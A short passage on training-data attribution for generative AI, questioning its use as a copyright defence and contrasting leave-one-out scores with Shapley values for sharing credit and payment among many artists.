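Attribution has also been suggested as something that could help developers in copyright cases, by undermining the claim that they had access to a work. That seems doubtful, since a developer who trained on the work had access to it.

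Images can contribute together even when each has only a small effect. If two documents state the same fact, leave-one-out scores give each document zero credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each one half. A large group of artists could therefore still share a payment, but dividing it requires a rule for sharing credit, which an estimate of the effect of removing one artist does not provide.
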